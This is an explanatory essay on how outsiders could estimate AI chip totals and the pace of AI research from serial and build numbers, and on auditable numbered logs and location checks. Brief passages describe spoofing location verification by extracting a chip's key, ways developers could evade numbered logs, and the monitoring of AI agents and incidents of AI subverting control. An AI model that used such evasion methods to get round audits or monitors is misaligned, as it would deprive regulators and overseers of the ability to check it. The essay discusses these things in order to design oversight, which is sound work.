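Many of the chips that run AI models have serial numbers, though the models themselves do not. Companies make these chips by the million and ship them around the world, so they are the part of the AI industry most like wartime tanks and tyres. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images, and the largest supplier is the American company NVIDIA.

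### What the chips carry

In a guide to finding serial numbers, NVIDIA (2023) tells customers that every one of its GPUs has a printed label with a serial number and a bar code. Owners can also read the number with a one-line command, without opening the server. The main markings are:

| Marking | What it identifies | Who can read it | In order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board serial number | A board | Anyone who handles the board or runs the server | Possibly, in short series |
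| Electronic ID (UUID) | A single GPU | Anyone who runs the server | No known order |
| Production date field | When the board was made | The server's administrator, on some models | By date |
| Date and lot codes on processor and memory | A batch of chips | Anyone who takes the board apart | By date |
| Secret signing key | A single chip | Nobody, but the chip can use it to prove its identity | No |

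NVIDIA's programming documentation page *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_serial* describes each board's serial number as globally unique. According to NVIDIA's manual for the one-line command, several GPUs on one board might share a number, so a count of boards can be lower than a count of GPUs.

A unique number need not be part of an ordered series, and NVIDIA does not appear to have published an explanation of the digits. But its guide prints six examples, and they follow a pattern:

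| Serial number | Digits 1–3 | Digits 4–5 | Digits 6–7 | Digits 8–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1565019031035 | 156 | 50 | 19 | 031035 |
| 1560220011008 | 156 | 02 | 20 | 011008 |
| 1560220012233 | 156 | 02 | 20 | 012233 |
| 1334520030199 | 133 | 45 | 20 | 030199 |
| 0002622210000 | 000 | 26 | 22 | 210000 |
| 0321719078904 | 032 | 17 | 19 | 078904 |

The fourth and fifth digits are never above 50, and the sixth and seventh are always between 19 and 22, so they look like a week and a year. The first three numbers come from one machine, and on this reading its GPUs were all made within about a month, which is plausible. The fifth number belongs to an H100, a GPU widely used for AI. Its digits would mean the 26th week of 2022, about two months before the August 2022 log in which it appears. The last example doesn't fit, because its digits would mean April 2019 but the board's production date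 field gives April 2021. NVIDIA may have altered some of the examples before printing them, since the H100's number ends in four zeros.

The last six digits could be a running count, but not one that never restarts, because the GPU from December 2019 has a higher number than the two from January 2020. A count that restarts every January doesn't fit well either, since output would have had to jump from about 600 boards a week to about 6,000. If the count restarts every week, the same source made at least 12,233 boards in the second week of 2020. But six examples are too few to tell whether NVIDIA uses every number, or whether different GPU models share a series. A few thousand serial numbers would probably be enough to answer both questions, just as a larger sample of tyres was enough to work out how Continental numbered its output.

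Collecting that many looks feasible. A user in the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers* checked whether consumer graphics cards report serial numbers (they apparently don't) by looking through output that other people had posted online. Repairers, customs officers and buyers of second-hand servers could supply more serial numbers.

The largest AI companies would be badly underrepresented in such a sample, because few outsiders see their servers. As with the surplus of aircraft tyres, this does little harm if their GPUs are numbered in the same series as everyone else's. If NVIDIA numbers these companies' GPUs separately, the analyst would miss them, as the London analysts missed the test rockets. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, which run mostly in data centres that outsiders cannot enter.

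### What teardowns have shown

In the best-known examination of AI chips, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart several Ascend 910Cs, made by the Chinese company Huawei, in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights concluded that Taiwan's TSMC had made the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. TechInsights also found an older type of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and components from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

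The London analysts did something similar with the V-2 that came down in Sweden, when a tiny inspector's stamp led them to Polte. The chip teardown also gave a rough date. A forum repost of the Bloomberg report, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, quotes TSMC as saying that the dies appeared to be the kind TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent product. TSMC added that it had since stopped making and shipping that chip. Huawei was therefore probably drawing on a stockpile.

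No published teardown appears to have produced a count. The available figures for Huawei come from industry sources and analysts. Sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Each 910C contains two dies, so that is enough for a million chips. The forum repost gives an estimate of 2.9 million dies from the research firm SemiAnalysis, enough for 1.45 million chips.

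Both results are upper limits, because Huawei spoils some chips in assembly and uses some of the dies in an older product, the 910B. It could also run out of memory before it runs out of dies, much as the V-1 assemblers ran out of sheet metal. Neither figure includes the dies Huawei can get from a Chinese factory.

Teardowns could help with this last point even without serial numbers. If TechInsights opened ten randomly chosen 910Cs and found TSMC dies in all of them, the share with other dies would very probably be below 26 per cent. With 50 chips, the limit would fall to about 6 per cent. But the firm must first obtain the chips, and its samples are hardly random. The US government has also acquired Ascend chips, according to SemiAnalysis, as quoted in a TechPowerUp forum post. The government has not publicly reported learning anything from their serial numbers.

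### How analysts estimate chip totals now

The research group Epoch AI publishes probably the most complete public estimates. For NVIDIA, it splits each quarter's reported revenue among chip models, using the company's comments on its earnings, and then divides by the price of each model to estimate the number of chips. NVIDIA's revenue from computing products was $102.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. If all of that had come from GPUs, NVIDIA would have sold 3.4 million at $30,000 each, or 4.1 million at $25,000 each.

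Epoch AI attaches ranges to its estimates. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, its *AI chip production* gives 147,645 units in the first quarter of 2022, with a 90 per cent range from 113,423 to 191,482, so the true number could easily be a fifth lower or a quarter higher.

Accounts are less useful for Amazon, which mostly rents out its Trainium chips instead of selling them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* relies mainly on two data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, which together held an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. Epoch AI thinks these are perhaps half of all Trainium2s in use, which implies a total of about 2.6 million. The total would be 3.25 million if the share were 40 per cent, and about 2.2 million if it were 60 per cent.

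The number of chips can also be estimated from electrical power. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 0.6 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses that figure to estimate the company's chip count. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 0.6 gigawatts would run about 430,000 of them.

Analysts can also estimate how many chips a factory could make by multiplying the number of silicon wafers it can process by the number of good chips per wafer. Like the wartime estimates based on prewar capacity, this doesn't show how many the factory actually made.

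Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* combines several kinds of evidence to estimate that companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a lower figure, more than 15 million sold, possibly for an earlier date. The estimate of running chips is 4 million lower than the estimate of chips sold because Epoch AI assumes that chips take three months to go from sale to use, and it estimates that about 4 million H100-equivalents were sold in the last three months of 2025. If the lag were six months and sales in the previous quarter had been 3 million, only 13 million would have been running.

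These totals measure computing capacity, not the number of chips. The 147,645 A100s, for example, count as 46,554 H100-equivalents, or about a third of an H100 each. An analyst who counted GPUs from serial numbers would still need to know how many were of each model to estimate capacity.

### What serial numbers would add

Epoch AI's range for the A100 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 per cent. If NVIDIA had numbered that quarter's A100s in one unbroken series, six serial numbers sampled at random would have given an estimate at least as precise.

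If the series really restart every week at each factory, the analyst needs more serial numbers, but still a feasible number of them. Suppose three factories each begin a new series every week, for about 150 series a year, all of similar size and starting at 1. Estimating the size of a series from a single serial number gives an error of 58 per cent. These errors largely cancel over 150 series, so one random serial number from each would give the year's total to within about 5 per cent. In practice the serial numbers collected would be spread less evenly, and collectors would need several hundred to cover most of the series.

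An estimate from serial numbers would also not depend on prices or revenue, which is perhaps its main advantage. If Epoch AI has the average price wrong, its estimates for every quarter may be wrong in the same direction. Serial numbers could reveal such an error, but they wouldn't show who is using the chips. Since September 2026, Epoch AI has estimated that separately (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

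### Registries and location checks

A complete registry would make these estimates unnecessary, because the total would be the number of serial numbers recorded as chips left the factory. NVIDIA almost certainly has such records for its own boards, but others may not be able to see them, and the records may not show where the chips are now.

American lawmakers are more interested in where the chips are, because smugglers evade US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Their main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 (wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*). A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). By July, negotiators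 were expected to add it to the Senate's annual defence bill (Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)).

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bill and related measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

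The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several methods from which the Commerce Department could choose, so the Act would not necessarily create a registry. Inspectors could audit or inventory the chips at the buyer's site. An American company that controls the chips could certify that all of them are accounted for. Or the chips could answer signals from trusted servers. The first two methods come closest to a registry because accounting for every chip requires a list.

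The signal method, known as ping-based verification, relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 120 miles in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within that time is at most about 60 miles away. Network delays can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not closer.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The method also can't show who is using a chip, and a Chinese company may rent chips abroad. A capable adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere else, for example by extracting its secret key and answering the location checks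 from a computer in a permitted country.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). NVIDIA did not respond to a request for comment. Foster's account is plausible, since the company already had a tool for checking where its chips are.

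NVIDIA had also objected to a stronger measure, a kill switch that would let someone disable exported chips remotely. It argued that kill switches and secret backdoors would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). A location check doesn't need a kill switch, though buyers may worry that location checks will lead to kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that ping-based checks protect privacy and would let the government approve more exports.

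Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a smuggler may have time to prepare. Rehman also objects that the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the first requirements.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that NVIDIA had previously opposed tighter controls. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, probably less than 3 per cent of what NVIDIA sells in a year. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will start.

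Even with a registry, inspectors would need to check a sample of the chips to verify it. Suppose a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000 of them. An inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector should read the numbers electronically, because a smuggler can stick copied labels on other boards.

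Serial numbers from seized chips could then show how much smuggling the inspections miss. Suppose inspectors have listed 5,000 chips as missing, and police in several countries seize 50 smuggled ones, of which 20 are on the list. The list seems to contain 40 per cent of all smuggled chips, so the total is about 12,500. The estimate will be too low if the police found the chips by following up the list. It would also exclude Huawei's chips, which would not be in any American registry.

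## How much could markings tell outsiders about the pace of AI development?

Chip counts can show how much computing power AI companies have, but not how fast those companies are improving their models. The London analysts measured a factory's pace by subtracting one gearbox number from a later one and dividing by the time between them. To do the same for an AI developer, outsiders would need items numbered in order, a fair sample of them, and the date the developer made each one. Each item would also have to represent roughly the same amount of progress, whenever it was made.

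Finding a series of numbers that runs in order is probably the easiest part. The version numbers of coding tools nearly do, and private code repositories often contain a series that does, though outsiders rarely see it.

A fair sample is harder to get because outsiders mostly see only what a company releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. That pattern no longer fits when unreleased models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. The missing models are mostly the newest, like the tanks that had not yet left Germany, so leaving them out hides recent progress.

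Dates matter because the delay between making a model and releasing it can change. If every model is released 42 days after staff start using it, as Mythos Preview was, all the release dates shift equally and still give the correct rate of progress. If the delay shrinks, releases bunch together and progress looks faster than it is.

The hardest condition to meet is that each item counted represents about the same amount of output over time. One Panther took about as much steel and labour as the next, so twice as many Panthers meant roughly twice as much production. But one version of an AI model may correct a minor fault, while the next is a large advance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic made as much progress in the two months before Mythos Preview as would normally take half a year, but a count of versions would rise by only one. By contrast, *DeepMind Says Its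 AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November 2026. These differed in how they traded speed against depth, so they were at least partly variations on one model.

More data can help with the other conditions. A larger sample may reveal gaps in the numbering, and a single leaked document may supply the dates. But a thousand build numbers would not show how much any one build improved the model. Progress per build may also shrink as research speeds up, because the AI tools that help researchers also make small changes very easy.

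### An invented example

Suppose an AI company's app displays an internal build number when it crashes, and users report build 1,200 on 1 March, build 1,800 on 1 June and build 3,000 on 1 September. The company made 600 builds in the first three months, or 200 a month, and 1,200 in the next three, or 400 a month. Three sightings are enough for this calculation if the app always runs the latest build, just as one new tank was enough to update a gearbox estimate.

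The company's research may have doubled in speed, but the increase could have other causes. Engineers may now put five changes into each build instead of ten, which doubles the number of builds without any extra work. The company may have started building its software automatically every night. Nightly builds of seven versions would add about 210 a month, enough to explain the whole increase. Or the company may have changed its numbering rule in June, so that every change now uses two numbers, one for each of two types of chip.

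The dates could also be wrong. If build 1,800 was already a month old when a user reported it on 1 June, the company made 600 builds in two months and then 1,200 in four, which is a steady 300 a month.

A series that combines several teams' work can speed up even when none of the teams does. AI revenue is an example. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew. Build numbers speed up in the same way if a fast-growing team and a slow one share a build counter.

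Outsiders with many more sightings could test some of these explanations. Automatic builds would continue at the same rate through weekends and holidays. If each change takes one number for each type of chip, users with one type might see only even numbers. A new rule would change the rate overnight, whereas faster research would probably raise it gradually. The London analysts used similar reasoning when they looked at the last two digits of chassis numbers and found the half-empty blocks. But outsiders could not tell from the numbers alone that engineers had halved the size of their changes.

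### How much research is eight times as much code?

Anthropic has published a figure with the same weakness. It reported that its contributors each added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked out what this might mean for research (Kwa 2026). The conclusions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them.

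Kwa starts from a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs, in this case code and everything else a researcher does:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β is a half and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times as much research per person. The result barely changes if code is easier or harder to substitute for other work than the formula assumes.

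The figure changes more if the code itself has changed. AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers the figure to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. In an earlier METR experiment, ten of the developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they were allowed to use AI as when they weren't. If the true factor is 1.83, the eightfold increase is about 4.4-fold, and each researcher produces between 1.84 and 2.08 times as much. Staff may also be writing software they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project.

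Kwa's central estimate is that each person does about 2.5 times as much research. The company's overall research speeds up by less because experiments also need chips. In one estimate Kwa cites, overall speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55, so 2.83 times the labour gives only 1.77 times the speed.

The same conversion applies to the invented example. If the number of builds tracks the amount of code, and the numbers of people and chips stay the same, doubling the builds means about 1.41 times as much research per person and 1.21 times the overall speed.

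Kwa's estimate may be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. An October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, offered a more sceptical guess, that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because much of that code would have little value. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but the objection still applies to any count of lines or builds.

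### What developers report about themselves

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80 per cent of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next at difficult points in research. Claude matched the human researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

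In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. The best-known result is that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though it did none of the work entirely on its own.

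IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic got this figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's role from no involvement to full autonomy. If the two models share a tendency to overrate Claude's role, a large sample will not correct it, just as hearing the same rumour from more prisoners did not help the Allies.

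Anthropic's earlier evidence was weaker. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support strong conclusions about risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report from October, found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. However, Faisal reports that in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in Gemini 4's quality and faster releases. Both statements can be true. AI may have contributed a lot to Gemini 4 while other parts of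 the research still set the overall pace, and Kavukcuoglu was speaking after three more releases. But an outsider would get a very different impression from each statement.

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 19 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

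Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The investigators knew the dates of unreleased models and could see their test scores, yet were still unsure whether the pace of progress had risen slightly or nearly tripled, so an outsider with a few build numbers could hardly estimate it more precisely.

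Developers' public wording can also be less informative than their private estimates. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, with the true figure plausibly above it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

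Markings could test parts of these claims:

| Claim | What markings could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code | The share of changes with an AI authorship label, for someone with access to the private code | How much of each labelled change Claude wrote |
| Each contributor adds eight times as much code | The number of changes | Their length and usefulness |
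| Claude leads 26% of research and development | Almost nothing | Who chose the problem and directed the work |
| Google's research has not sped up significantly | The number and dates of releases | How large an advance each release was |
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | The number and dates of models, including unreleased ones if they share a series | How capable each model is |

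Markings are most useful here for catching badly wrong claims. If a company said its staff were adding eight times as many changes a day as before, but the change numbers in its release notes were rising no faster, the discrepancy would need explaining. Markings are much less useful for telling whether research has sped up by a factor of 1.4 or 1.9.

### Numbering that an auditor could check

All these identifiers provide evidence only by accident, and a developer can remove them at any time. Governments or auditors could instead ask developers to keep records of their pace of development. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that evidence about AI automating AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, and recommends carefully designed transparency measures.

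*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes measures that companies could track, including how they divide their computing power, how researchers spend their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. It suggests that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to go further and embed outside evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor such measures and report incidents.

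Some reporting is already compulsory. A California law signed in September 2025 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of such models to document and report serious incidents since August 2025. But regulators cannot tell from the reports they receive whether other incidents went unreported.

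Consecutive numbers could help with this. European tax rules require businesses to number their invoices in sequence, which makes a missing sale easier to spot. An AI developer could do the same with training runs, giving each one the next number when it starts, before anyone knows whether it will succeed. If the log went from run 4,117 to run 4,119, an auditor would ask about run 4,118. Model versions and incidents could have their own series.

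The developer must not be able to renumber the log later, so each entry could include a hash of the one before it. If the auditor saves the newest hash every week, removing or rewriting an older entry would change every later hash, and the log would no longer match the auditor's copies.

This would not catch a run that the developer never logged. To find one, the auditor has to start from the chips, picking chip-hours at random and checking which numbered run was using the chip in each. If unlogged runs take up 2 per cent of a company's computing time, a random sample of 150 chip-hours has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from an unlogged run. The usage data should come from someone other than the developer if possible, such as the company that owns the data centre.

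Incidents are harder to number because somebody has to decide what counts as one, and a developer that wants a short list can classify fewer events as incidents. Numbering the alarms that monitoring software raises automatically would be safer. In August 2026, according to IT之家, Anthropic's software blocked about one in every 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents, or over 21,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these went to human reviewers.

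An auditor could sample the rest to see whether the system had missed anything serious. But if 300 randomly chosen transcripts were all harmless, up to 1 per cent of the total could still be serious, or about 1,000 a week. Numbering would show that the record was complete, but finding rare incidents would take a much larger sample or a better way of choosing which transcripts to read.

Software can write the log automatically, so most of the effort would go into auditing it. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks for a single company, and a regulator would have to repeat the work regularly at several companies.

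Trade secrecy is a more serious objection. A rival that learned how many training runs a company starts each month would have the kind of information that analysts in London got from German gearboxes. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A developer could give its models and runs random public labels and show the ordered list only to auditors, who would publish their conclusions. The public would have to trust the auditors, as readers of METR's report already have to.

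Developers could also evade the system without deleting anything. They could keep a second log, much as the Germans numbered test rockets in a separate series, or combine 20 experiments into one numbered run. A rule that every job above a certain size needs its own number would encourage them to split large jobs into small ones. Auditors could discourage these tactics by recording each run's chip-hours and comparing the total with the company's computing capacity. Chip-hours would also be a more consistent unit than runs or builds, although they measure a company's research effort rather than its progress.
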